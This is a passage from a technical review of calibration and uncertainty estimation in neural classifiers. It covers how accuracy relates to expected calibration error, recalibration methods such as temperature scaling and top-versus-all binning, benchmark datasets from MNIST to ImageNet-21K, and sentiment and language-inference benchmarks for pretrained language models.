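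A network learns by reducing its NLL on the training images. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can reduce the NLL further by becoming more confident. Suppose a network gives every image logits of 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and training doubles them. An image's NLL falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the top class is correct, but rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second class is correct. The top class is nearly always correct on the training images, so doubling the logits lowers the NLL on nearly all of them. On new images, it lowers the average NLL only if the top class is correct at least 74% of the time, and the 110-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72%.

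Guo and colleagues trained a similar ResNet that randomly skips layers during training. When they reduced the size of the training steps after 250 passes through the training set, test error and test NLL both dropped at once. For the rest of training, NLL got worse while test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the version with the fewest errors would therefore have kept an overconfident one. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by the same number, reduced the finished network's NLL from 1.12 to 0.86, so most of the increase in NLL came from the overall scale of the logits.

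Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, turned this mechanism into a rule of thumb. They found that networks trained on NLL are almost always well calibrated on their own training data. They also found that calibration error grows between training and test data by no more than the error rate does. Together, these observations give

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}$$

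In one experiment, a small network trained on 10,000 images of cars and trucks misclassified more than 20% of the test images early in training but had an ECE below 0.05. By the end, it made far fewer mistakes, but its ECE had risen almost to its error rate, which means it was nearly certain of its wrong answers too. A network that received new images throughout training, and so could not memorize them, kept a low ECE over a wide range of test error rates.

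By this rule, test accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model's calibration. Of two models with 80% test accuracy, one with 82% training accuracy should have an ECE of at most about 0.02, while one with 100% training accuracy could have an ECE as high as 0.20. The rule is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues did not settle exactly when it holds.

### Newer models that are both accurate and calibrated

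Accuracy could still be a useful proxy if accurate models were also well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for this. The study covered 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including several that did not exist in 2017. One of these was the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture designed for language. On ImageNet, ViTs and two other recent families, MLP-Mixer and BiT, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. The newest architectures were still better calibrated after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues concluded that there is no general trend for accurate networks to be poorly calibrated.

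Within most model families, though, larger and more accurate models were still slightly less well calibrated. The largest ViT that Minderer and colleagues compared had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The amount of data used for pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset, affected accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. One BiT network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data explained why some families were better calibrated than others, and the researchers suspected that architecture was the reason.

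Accuracy and calibration were much more closely correlated under distribution shift. The researchers tested the same networks on blurred and other corrupted photographs, on drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes, and on photographs selected because an older network had misclassified them. Across these datasets, the more accurate networks were also better calibrated. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but tended to be better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

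Part of the apparent link between accuracy and calibration may come from how expected calibration error (ECE) is computed. Chance adds almost three times as much to a bin's squared gap between confidence and accuracy at 50% accuracy as at 90%, so less accurate networks have more spurious calibration error, especially with many bins. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate BiT networks could appear better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending only on the number of bins.

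Minderer and colleagues' main results divide 40,000 images into 100 bins of 400. In a bin at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.016 between confidence and accuracy, which is as large as many of the differences being compared. The comparison between model families is more reliable than this suggests, because they repeated it with NLL and the Brier score, which don't need bins. After they removed the part of each score that accuracy predicts, the relationships between the families were largely the same.

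### The link changes sign between architectures

Galil and colleagues found no such link across their 523 ImageNet classifiers. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all the models, the correlation of accuracy with calibration was close to zero, and its correlation with AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.03. Individual architectures often had a strong correlation, but its direction varied. In this table, positive numbers mean that more accurate models had better confidence:

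| Architecture | Models | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCiT | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 | 0.64 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |

Replacing a small XCiT with a larger, more accurate one would usually improve calibration but make the model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With DLA, the same change would usually worsen calibration and improve the ranking. Some of these model families are small, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. But the correlations for XCiT and RegNetY are so strong, with opposite signs, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

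This does not necessarily contradict the results of Minderer and colleagues, who compared a limited number of model families and found that the best recent ones led in both accuracy and calibration. Galil and colleagues tested the models available in two public libraries, which covered many more architectures and training methods. They also found that some ViTs beat every other model in both calibration and ranking. One of these reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of ImageNet images it was most confident about.

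Other ViTs, trained differently, had no such advantage. Galil and colleagues compared the training recipes but could not find the reason. More pretraining data, the choice of optimizer, and elaborate image distortions during training did not explain it. Plex L was pretrained on four billion images and meant to give reliable uncertainty estimates, but its AUROC was 0.877, lower than the 0.885 of a smaller ViT with far less pretraining data.

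The training method that helped most was distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs. It usually improved both ECE and AUROC, even when the imitated network was much worse on both. Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC, the measure of ranking, on all 11 networks that Galil and colleagues tested, while accuracy hardly changed. In one network, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.4% and AUROC from 0.863 to 0.844.

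More recent studies have not found a consistent relationship between accuracy and calibration either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined 326 ImageNet models and found that more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, but it does not list accuracy among the qualities with a statistically significant link to calibration error. Individual results varied widely. For example, the much newer Hiera-B was more accurate than ResNet50, a standard network from 2016 (85% against 76%), but had a higher calibration error on the paper's combined measure (0.0130 against 0.0021). For medical models that process images and text, *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that the correlation between accuracy and ECE depended on the underlying network and the calibration method.

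### When accuracy and calibration improve together automatically

Even a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration need not mean that accurate models are better at judging their own answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two models that behave identically when they are right and identically when they are wrong, and differ only in how often they are right. Suppose that both average 90% confidence on right answers and 70% on wrong ones. At accuracy $a$, the average confidence exceeds the accuracy by

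$$0.9a + 0.7(1-a) - a = 0.7 - 0.8a$$

Suppose two models both average 90% confidence on their right answers and 70% on their wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy is then overconfident by 6 percentage points, and one with 50% accuracy by 30 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than this difference, so the second model gets a much worse score. But if the full distributions of confidence on right and on wrong answers are the same for both models, their AUROC is also the same, which means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both.

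If a model reports 95% confidence on every task, its ECE on each task is the distance between 95% and its accuracy, so on tasks where its accuracy is below 95%, lower accuracy means higher ECE. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found nearly this pattern in language models that reason at length before they answer and then state their confidence in words or numbers. The models were overconfident, and their ECE tended to be higher on tasks where they were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and ECE across tasks ranged from −0.69 for the Claude model to −1 for the Gemini model.

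This probably also explains some of what Minderer and colleagues found under distribution shift. Most networks lose accuracy faster than confidence as images become harder, so a network that stays accurate has less room to be overconfident. This benefits the user, but it comes from making fewer mistakes, and the network may be no better at recognizing the mistakes it still makes.

### What accuracy can stand in for

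Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. If a group of answers is 90% correct, their confidence can be at most 10 points too high, because it can't exceed 100%. Averaged over all groups, overconfidence can therefore add at most the model's error rate to its expected calibration error (ECE). The two most accurate networks in Guo and colleagues' study, on house numbers and Reuters news, also had the lowest ECE. But their ECE was 22% and 29% of their error rates, similar to the 25% for the ImageNet ResNet and well above the 11% for LeNet on CIFAR-100.

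High accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on average, but a model with 99% accuracy can still be completely certain of every wrong answer and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of just 0.01. High accuracy also doesn't limit underconfidence, which has more room to grow as accuracy rises. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, an underconfident network with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 0.038 for a ViT with 81.8%.

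A user choosing between two models may still do best with the more accurate one. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of networks in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated. They allowed the networks to decline to answer, and set one penalty for each wrong answer and another for each declined case. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty in most settings. For one BiT pair, this was true at every penalty they tried, as long as the networks declined no more than 70% of cases.

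This result depends only on the order of each network's confidences, because the calculation fixes the share of cases that each network declines. A network whose confidences were all 20 points too high would get the same result. It would do worse if the user set the threshold by the stated confidence, for example by accepting every answer above 95%.

An accurate network can also rank its predictions poorly by confidence. EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, could not exceed 95% accuracy however many cases it declined. Cattelan and Silva (2023) showed in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that this fault can be repaired. They scored the ranking on a scale from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44 with its softmax confidence and 0.35 after ordinary temperature scaling. Using the gap between its two highest logits instead, which requires no fitting,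 lowered the score to 0.19. A tuned formula that rescales each image's logits before taking the highest one lowered it to 0.17. The network could then answer 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%. The less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM, which had done better at low coverage before the repair, could answer 36% at the same error rate.

The likely cause was underconfidence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if a network leaves a little probability on each of the hundreds of implausible ones, its top probability can depend partly on these leftovers. The two highest logits are not affected by them. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the underconfidence comes from training methods that soften the labels, such as labeling a cat photograph 90% cat and 10% everything else. Galil and colleagues' data also suggest underconfidence, since most of the models whose ranking improved with temperature scaling had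 received a temperature below 1, which raises confidence.

Cattelan and Silva found similar gains in 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers. Once they had tuned the confidence scores, accuracy almost completely determined which classifier had the lower AURC. AURC depends heavily on accuracy by construction, but the coverage each classifier could reach at a required accuracy followed the same pattern. Accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing an ImageNet classifier that may decline to answer, provided its confidence scores are tuned first. Tuning doesn't make the confidence a trustworthy probability. The best-performing score isn't a probability, and the closest version that is one did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes made it worse. Tuning also takes a few hundred labelled images, which a developer could use to begin checking the model's confidence directly.

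## Which image classification tasks are used?

Most uncertainty benchmarks for images reuse collections that researchers first assembled to measure accuracy. The six most common ones range from ten classes to more than ten thousand:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Tuning images | Test images | Usual networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | part of the training images | 10,000 | LeNet-5 |
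| SVHN | 10 | 598,388 | 6,000 | 26,032 | ResNet |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | ResNet, Wide ResNet, DenseNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | ResNet, Wide ResNet, DenseNet |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 25,000 | 25,000 | ResNet-50, EfficientNet, ViT, ConvNeXt |
| ImageNet-21K | 10,450 | 11 million | 261,250 | 261,250 | MobileNetV3, ViT |

Researchers use the tuning images to fit temperature scaling or another recalibration method. The CIFAR and ImageNet splits follow *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), which randomly redraws the tuning and test images five times and averages the results.

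### What each dataset is good for

MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network can learn it in minutes, so it is useful for checking that a new method works at all. It is too easy for comparing methods, because testing confidence requires wrong answers and networks make few on MNIST. *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bui and Maifeld-Carucci, 2022) trained LeNet-5 in five ways, four of which added a side task such as working out the angle of a rotated image. All five versions were about 99% accurate, with roughly 110 mistakes each on the test set, and their ECE ranged only from 0.010 to 0.012. On CIFAR-10, the same five training methods produced ECEs from 0.08 to 0.24.

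SVHN also consists of digits, but they come from photographs of house numbers and often have cluttered backgrounds. Most of its training images belong to an extra set of easier examples. The 152-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested misclassified 2% of the test images, or about 515. Benchmarks now often use SVHN images as unfamiliar inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Training a network on them from scratch takes little enough compute that researchers can train ensembles and repeat runs, so many new methods are tested on them first. The two collections are the same size, but CIFAR-100 is much harder because it has only 600 images per class, against 6,000 in CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet made 621 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test set and 2,783 on the CIFAR-100 one, so CIFAR-100 provides far more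 evidence about whether confidence drops on wrong answers.

ImageNet is the main test for large networks. Its organizers never released the labels of the official test set, so researchers split the 50,000 validation images into tuning and test sets. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* uses half of the images for tuning, while Hekler and colleagues use 5,000 and test on the other 45,000.

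The number of tuning images can determine which recalibration method performs best. In one experiment with a 101-layer ResNet, extra tuning images did not improve temperature scaling, but a method that adjusts each class separately kept improving and overtook it at about 15,000 images. The two methods would therefore have ranked differently on a benchmark with 5,000 tuning images than on one with 25,000.

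ImageNet-21K is named for the roughly 21,000 classes in the full ImageNet collection. A cleaned version keeps 10,450 of them. The dataset mainly tests whether a method still works at this scale. Three of the recalibration programs in the 2024 paper ran out of memory on it.

### What changes with 1,000 classes or more

Many recalibration methods were designed for two classes. The usual way to extend them to more classes is one-versus-rest, which corrects the probability of each class separately. To correct the probability of "goldfish", the method compares that probability with how often the image really shows a goldfish. ImageNet's 25,000 tuning images include only 25 goldfish, so the correction uses 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. Separate corrections can also change which class has the highest probability, and therefore the network's answer.

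Other methods adjust all the classes together, but some of them need a great many parameters. Temperature scaling has one. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, which takes $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes:

$$K=10:\ 110 \qquad K=1{,}000:\ 1{,}001{,}000 \qquad K=10{,}450:\ \text{about 109 million}$$

A calibration method with far more parameters than tuning images can fit noise in the tuning set. Dirichlet calibration, a version of matrix scaling that penalizes large parameters, raised the ECE of a MobileNetV3 on ImageNet-21K from 12% to 59%.

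The number of parameters does not by itself determine how well a recalibration method works. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of these methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one model's predictions. Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but its penalties depend on the number of classes and tuning examples. In 20 experiments with images, it beat its competitors in almost 95% of comparisons. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were barely better than temperature scaling across the benchmarks with more than two classes.

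*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes a simpler solution called top-versus-all. It replaces the 1,000 questions about individual classes with the single question of whether the network's answer is right. If the network is 80% accurate, the 25,000 tuning images provide 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones. The method corrects only the confidence, so the answer can't change.

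The effect on histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, was large. These are ECEs in percent, averaged over the networks of each type:

| Dataset | Networks | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Binning, class by class | Binning, top-versus-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional | 6.04 | 4.65 | 9.56 | 1.02 |
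| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 16.46 | 3.67 | 5.13 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 4.40 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 6.27 | 8.92 | 7.89 | 0.12 |

With 100 or more classes, class-by-class binning lowered the ECE of the poorly calibrated ConvNeXts but raised that of the ViTs, and it was always far worse than the top-versus-all version. Temperature scaling also worsened the ViT's calibration on ImageNet-21K. This can happen because temperature scaling minimizes negative log-likelihood (NLL), which depends on the probability of the correct label and not directly on the confidence.

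Top-versus-all changes this for temperature scaling too, by minimizing NLL on correctness:

$$-\left[c \log \hat{p} + (1-c)\log(1-\hat{p})\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For right answers, the loss equals the ordinary NLL. For wrong answers, the new loss penalizes the confidence directly, whereas minimizing the ordinary NLL lowers it only indirectly, by raising the correct label's probability. The new loss reduced the ECE of the temperature-scaled ConvNeXts from 3.67% to 2.25%.

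Binning produced only about ten different confidence values, so many right and wrong answers were tied, a drawback that ECE doesn't measure. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.805 before recalibration, 0.800 after top-versus-all binning and 0.859 after temperature scaling. The paper therefore recommends binning when the confidence values themselves must be accurate, and a method such as temperature scaling when they must rank answers.

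Top-versus-all also does nothing for the probabilities of the other classes. The paper defends this partly on the ground that class-wise calibration error is uninformative with 1,000 classes, because the many probabilities near zero dominate it. Suppose that a network's probability for "goldfish" is close to 1 on 25 of 25,000 test images and close to 0 on the rest. If all 25 high probabilities are 10 percentage points too high, they add only

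$$\frac{25}{25{,}000} \times 0.10 = 0.0001$$

to the error for that class. Splitting the test set by predicted class and computing an ECE for each part doesn't work either, because about 25 answers then have to fill 15 bins.

This is a good argument against those two scores, but the other probabilities still matter. Vaicenavicius and colleagues' two street-image classifiers, for example, differ only in those probabilities. Berta and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much a method improves the Brier score of the whole probability vector. By this measure, smooth corrections did better than binning, which often made the predictions worse even as it improved ECE. But they applied binning class by class, so their results don't show how the top-versus-all version would have done.

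### Uncertainty Baselines and its successors

Two research groups can train the same network on the same images and get very different results. On CIFAR-10, Bui and Maifeld-Carucci's Wide ResNet 28-10, a network with 28 wide layers, reached 86.9% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. The version in Google's *uncertainty-baselines* repository reaches 96.0% accuracy. Whether a new method beats the baseline could easily depend on which version it is compared with.

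*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) is a repository meant to give researchers well-tuned versions of existing methods to compare against. It implements 19 methods across 9 tasks, including some on text and tabular data, with at least five scores per task. Not every method covers every task, so there are 83 baselines in total. ImageNet has 12 methods and the CIFAR collections have 11, but MNIST has only one.

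An experiment combines a dataset, a base network, an uncertainty method and a set of scores. For Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, a single script loads the images, builds a Wide ResNet 28-10 with dropout, trains it with settings the researchers have already tuned, and saves it. A separate library loads the trained network and measures its accuracy, calibration error, performance when it can leave some images unclassified, and running time, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Anyone with a new method can copy the script and change only the part that differs.

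Tuning is a large part of the work. For detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, Nado and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 trials to choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. In October 2021, this was the only task for which the full tuning results and trained networks were public, according to Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*.

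Google's *uncertainty-baselines* repository was still receiving changes on 29 April 2025, though these may not have included new methods. It had 122 open issues on that date.

In 2022, Dustin Tran and colleagues extended the approach to large pretrained models with Plex. They tested versions of a vision transformer and of the language model T5 on 10 types of task and 40 datasets. The tasks covered calibration, unfamiliar inputs, and adapting to new data from a few examples. Their aim was to build a single pretrained model that does well on all the tasks, whereas the earlier work had compared many methods on one modest network.

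Uncertainty Baselines relies mostly on TensorFlow, Google's software for training networks. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for the rival PyTorch, with 26 scores and 27 ready-made datasets. Its methods share one training and testing routine, so a user can combine them, for example by building an ensemble of networks that each use Monte Carlo dropout. The library can also save a separate copy of the network at the point in training where each score is best, not only where accuracy is highest.

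Lafage and colleagues demonstrated the library on ImageNet with three separately trained copies of ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer:

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage at 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 67.6% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 67.9% |

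The paper labels the ECE values as percentages, but 0.01% is less than chance alone would produce, so they must be fractions. The ensemble was better than the single network on everything except ECE, probably because averaging networks that disagree lowers the confidence, which makes an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident. Rescaling with a single temperature corrected the underconfidence.

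Even with shared code, a comparison can be unfair if one method uses extra data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares several recalibration methods, one of which uses out-of-distribution images during tuning. The researchers also used those images to tune the other methods, to test whether any advantage came from the method or from the extra images.

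### How well calibrated are recent vision models?

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were mostly overconfident, but many newer ones are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the newer networks were more accurate but consistently underconfident. The three newer designs are often called foundation models because they learn from a large general image collection before they are fine-tuned on ImageNet.

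Their underconfidence was easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and an older ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. A benchmark that reports calibration only before temperature scaling would therefore rank the ViT higher, even though ConvNeXt is better calibrated for any user who can set aside some images to tune the temperature.

The age of the design probably does not matter. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* also found that most ImageNet networks were underconfident, and one of the clearest cases was ResNet-50, which Hekler and colleagues count among the older designs. The two studies used different trained copies of it. Results for ViT-B/16 also vary between copies. Hekler and colleagues' copy had an ECE of 0.038 and Lafage and colleagues' copy about 0.01, although both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. These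 differences suggest that the details of training matter, such as the softened labels that Cattelan and Silva suspected. Hekler and colleagues did not test possible causes, which would have required training many large networks.

The newest network designs in that study date from 2022 and 2023. The vision part of *CalArena* appeared in 2026 but includes no newer networks, because it reuses predictions from that study and from a 2019 collection.

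Good calibration on ImageNet also doesn't guarantee good calibration on other datasets. The model CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, without training on the dataset it is tested on. In the 2024 paper, its average ECE was 2% on ImageNet, the lowest of any model family, but 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100.

Hekler and colleagues found a similar problem with medical images. They fine-tuned four of their networks on breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. On ImageNet, two flexible recalibration methods had beaten temperature scaling for every network, but on the medical images temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. The medical datasets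 are much smaller, with only 780 images in the ultrasound collection, so a flexible method has far less data to learn from.

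## How are sentiment analysis and other text classification tasks used?

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. It became a standard test for text classifiers largely because people who review films, restaurants or products online usually add a star rating, so researchers can collect millions of labelled texts without paying anyone to read them. Reviews also cover many domains, so researchers can train a model on one kind of review and test it on another. Some texts are mixed, and if a review praises the acting but complains about the plot, a confidence near 50% may be the best a model can do.

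### The main collections

The accuracies below are rough figures for language models pretrained on general text:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Typical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 2 | 6,920 | 1,821 | 93–97% |
| SST-5 | sentences from film reviews | 5 | 8,544 | 2,210 | 55–60% |
| IMDb | whole film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 94–96% |
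| Yelp | reviews of restaurants and other businesses | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 97–98% |
| Amazon | product reviews | 2 | 3.6 million | 400,000 | 96–98% |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to be hard | 3 | about 94,000 | 4,320 | about 33% for the models it was built to fool |

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has two versions, SST-2 and SST-5. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks were overconfident on it. Its labels came from paid annotators rather than star ratings. Many researchers use the copy of SST-2 in GLUE, a collection of language tasks. GLUE does not release the test labels, so these researchers test on the 872 validation sentences instead.

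The two-class datasets leave out many of the mixed texts that make sentiment analysis an interesting test of uncertainty estimates. IMDb includes only reviews with at most 4 or at least 7 stars out of 10, the Amazon dataset drops three-star reviews, and SST-2 drops neutral sentences. SST-5 keeps the neutral sentences, and its five grades also require a model to distinguish "positive" from "very positive", which is often subjective.

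DynaSent is a dataset of positive, negative and neutral sentences. The first sentences came from Yelp reviews and were chosen because an existing model was likely to misclassify them. People were then asked to write sentences that fooled a stronger model. Five people labelled each sentence, so the dataset records how much readers disagree.

### Three tests from one set of reviews

A text classifier trained on one dataset can be tested in three ways. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on 25,000 IMDb reviews and used another 12,500 for tuning. For the first test, they compared the models' confidence with their accuracy on 12,500 held-out IMDb reviews. For the second, they did the same on 19,000 Yelp reviews, which have the same two labels but different vocabulary. The third test is detecting unfamiliar text. In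 its clearest form, the model is given text that isn't a review, such as a news article, and should be less confident than it is on reviews.

Xiao and colleagues also used the Yelp reviews for detection, which conflicts with the second test. If a model is right on 95% of both film and restaurant reviews, and its confidence is equally well calibrated on both, it passes the second test. But its confidence is about as high on Yelp as on IMDb, so it hardly separates the two, and the model fails the third test, detection. Xiao and colleagues set a threshold that 95% of the Yelp reviews fell below, and counted how many IMDb reviews also fell below it. The share was relatively high, which they suggest was because the models also predicted well on Yelp. A poor detection score is therefore not a fault when the model can still do the task.

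### What the first comparisons of pretrained models found

Xiao and colleagues compared BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, language models released between 2018 and 2020 with about 110 to 140 million parameters each. They tested the models on sentiment analysis, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and on choosing which of four sentences best continues a text. They trained each model six times and computed ECE with ten bins.

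All five models were less well calibrated on the new domain than on the familiar one. Their order stayed roughly the same across tasks, though XLNet's ECE rose the most. ELECTRA did best or close to best on ECE and also made the fewest errors. It had the best score for ranking too, but that score is the share of all pairs of answers in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. If no confidences are tied and the accuracy is $a$, this share is

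$$a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where AUROC is for separating right from wrong answers. A model with 95% accuracy and random confidence scores 0.024, the same as a model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. ELECTRA's lead in ranking may therefore come partly from its accuracy.

The larger versions of the five models, with about 340 million parameters, were slightly less well calibrated on familiar reviews but better calibrated on the new domain. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021) had reported the same pattern, and Minderer and colleagues found a similar one with ordinary and corrupted photographs.

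Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then ensembles of five models. A variational method applied only to the final layers increased ECE. The weak result for ensembles is surprising because they had done very well on images. Xiao and colleagues think the five members' predictions were too similar for averaging to help much because all five started from the same pretrained model.

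### Why some researchers avoided sentiment

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, deliberately left sentiment out. They wanted new domains on which accuracy falls substantially, and sentiment models lose too little. They used three other pairs of datasets:

- For inference, models trained on SNLI, which comes from image captions, and took a second test on MNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing.
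- For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and took a second test on pairs of tweets.
- For choosing the next sentence, they trained on SWAG and took a second test on HellaSWAG, whose wrong options exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

The study compared BERT and RoBERTa with older networks that had no such pretraining, including one called ESIM. These are averages over five training runs, in percent:

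| Training data and new data | Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, MNLI | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| SNLI, MNLI | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| SNLI, MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Quora, Twitter | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Quora, Twitter | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Quora, Twitter | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
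| SWAG, HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are generally both more accurate and better calibrated, but on Twitter RoBERTa had a higher ECE than ESIM. The Twitter results also show that calibration can get much worse while accuracy changes little. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4 points from Quora to Twitter, but its ECE rose by 7 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93% to 96% while it made more mistakes.

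On in-domain data, temperature scaling brought RoBERTa's ECE below 1% on all three tasks. But a temperature fitted on SWAG only reduced its ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 11.2%. The best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG and 2.77 for HellaSWAG, and a developer can't find the second value without labelled examples from the new domain.

Label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels, cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. Because the method lowers confidence in general, it helps when a model would be overconfident but worsens calibration when the model was already calibrated.

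### A recent BERT experiment

Lafage and colleagues included sentiment analysis in their 2025 tests of the Torch-Uncertainty library. They trained BERT on SST-2, set aside 3,000 training examples for tuning, and tested it on the 872 sentences from GLUE. The last column gives the AUROC for separating these sentences from unfamiliar text:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE | AUROC, familiar against unfamiliar |
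| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 92.6% | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble of three | 93.0% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.6% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The ensemble was best on every score, but the test set of 872 sentences is too small for most of these differences to mean much. The ensemble classified four more sentences correctly, 811 against 807. Its ECE was one percentage point better, a difference that by Roelofs and colleagues' estimate is far too small to detect in a test set this small.

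To save computation, the three members of the ensemble shared one BERT model and differed only in the small classifiers on top of it. Members this similar should disagree less than separately trained models, which makes the gain in detection from 0.70 to 0.75 more notable than its size suggests. The gain doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding about ensembles, which concerned calibration, not detection.

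The detection score is hard to interpret because Lafage and colleagues report only one average over two kinds of out-of-distribution text. Near out-of-distribution text expresses sentiment but isn't about films, while far out-of-distribution text comes from a different task. BERT may classify the near texts correctly, in which case it should be confident about them, but the average counts that confidence as failure. Separate scores would show whether the 0.70 comes from confident predictions on product reviews, which may be justified, or on texts that express no sentiment.

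### Large review collections as a test of the measures

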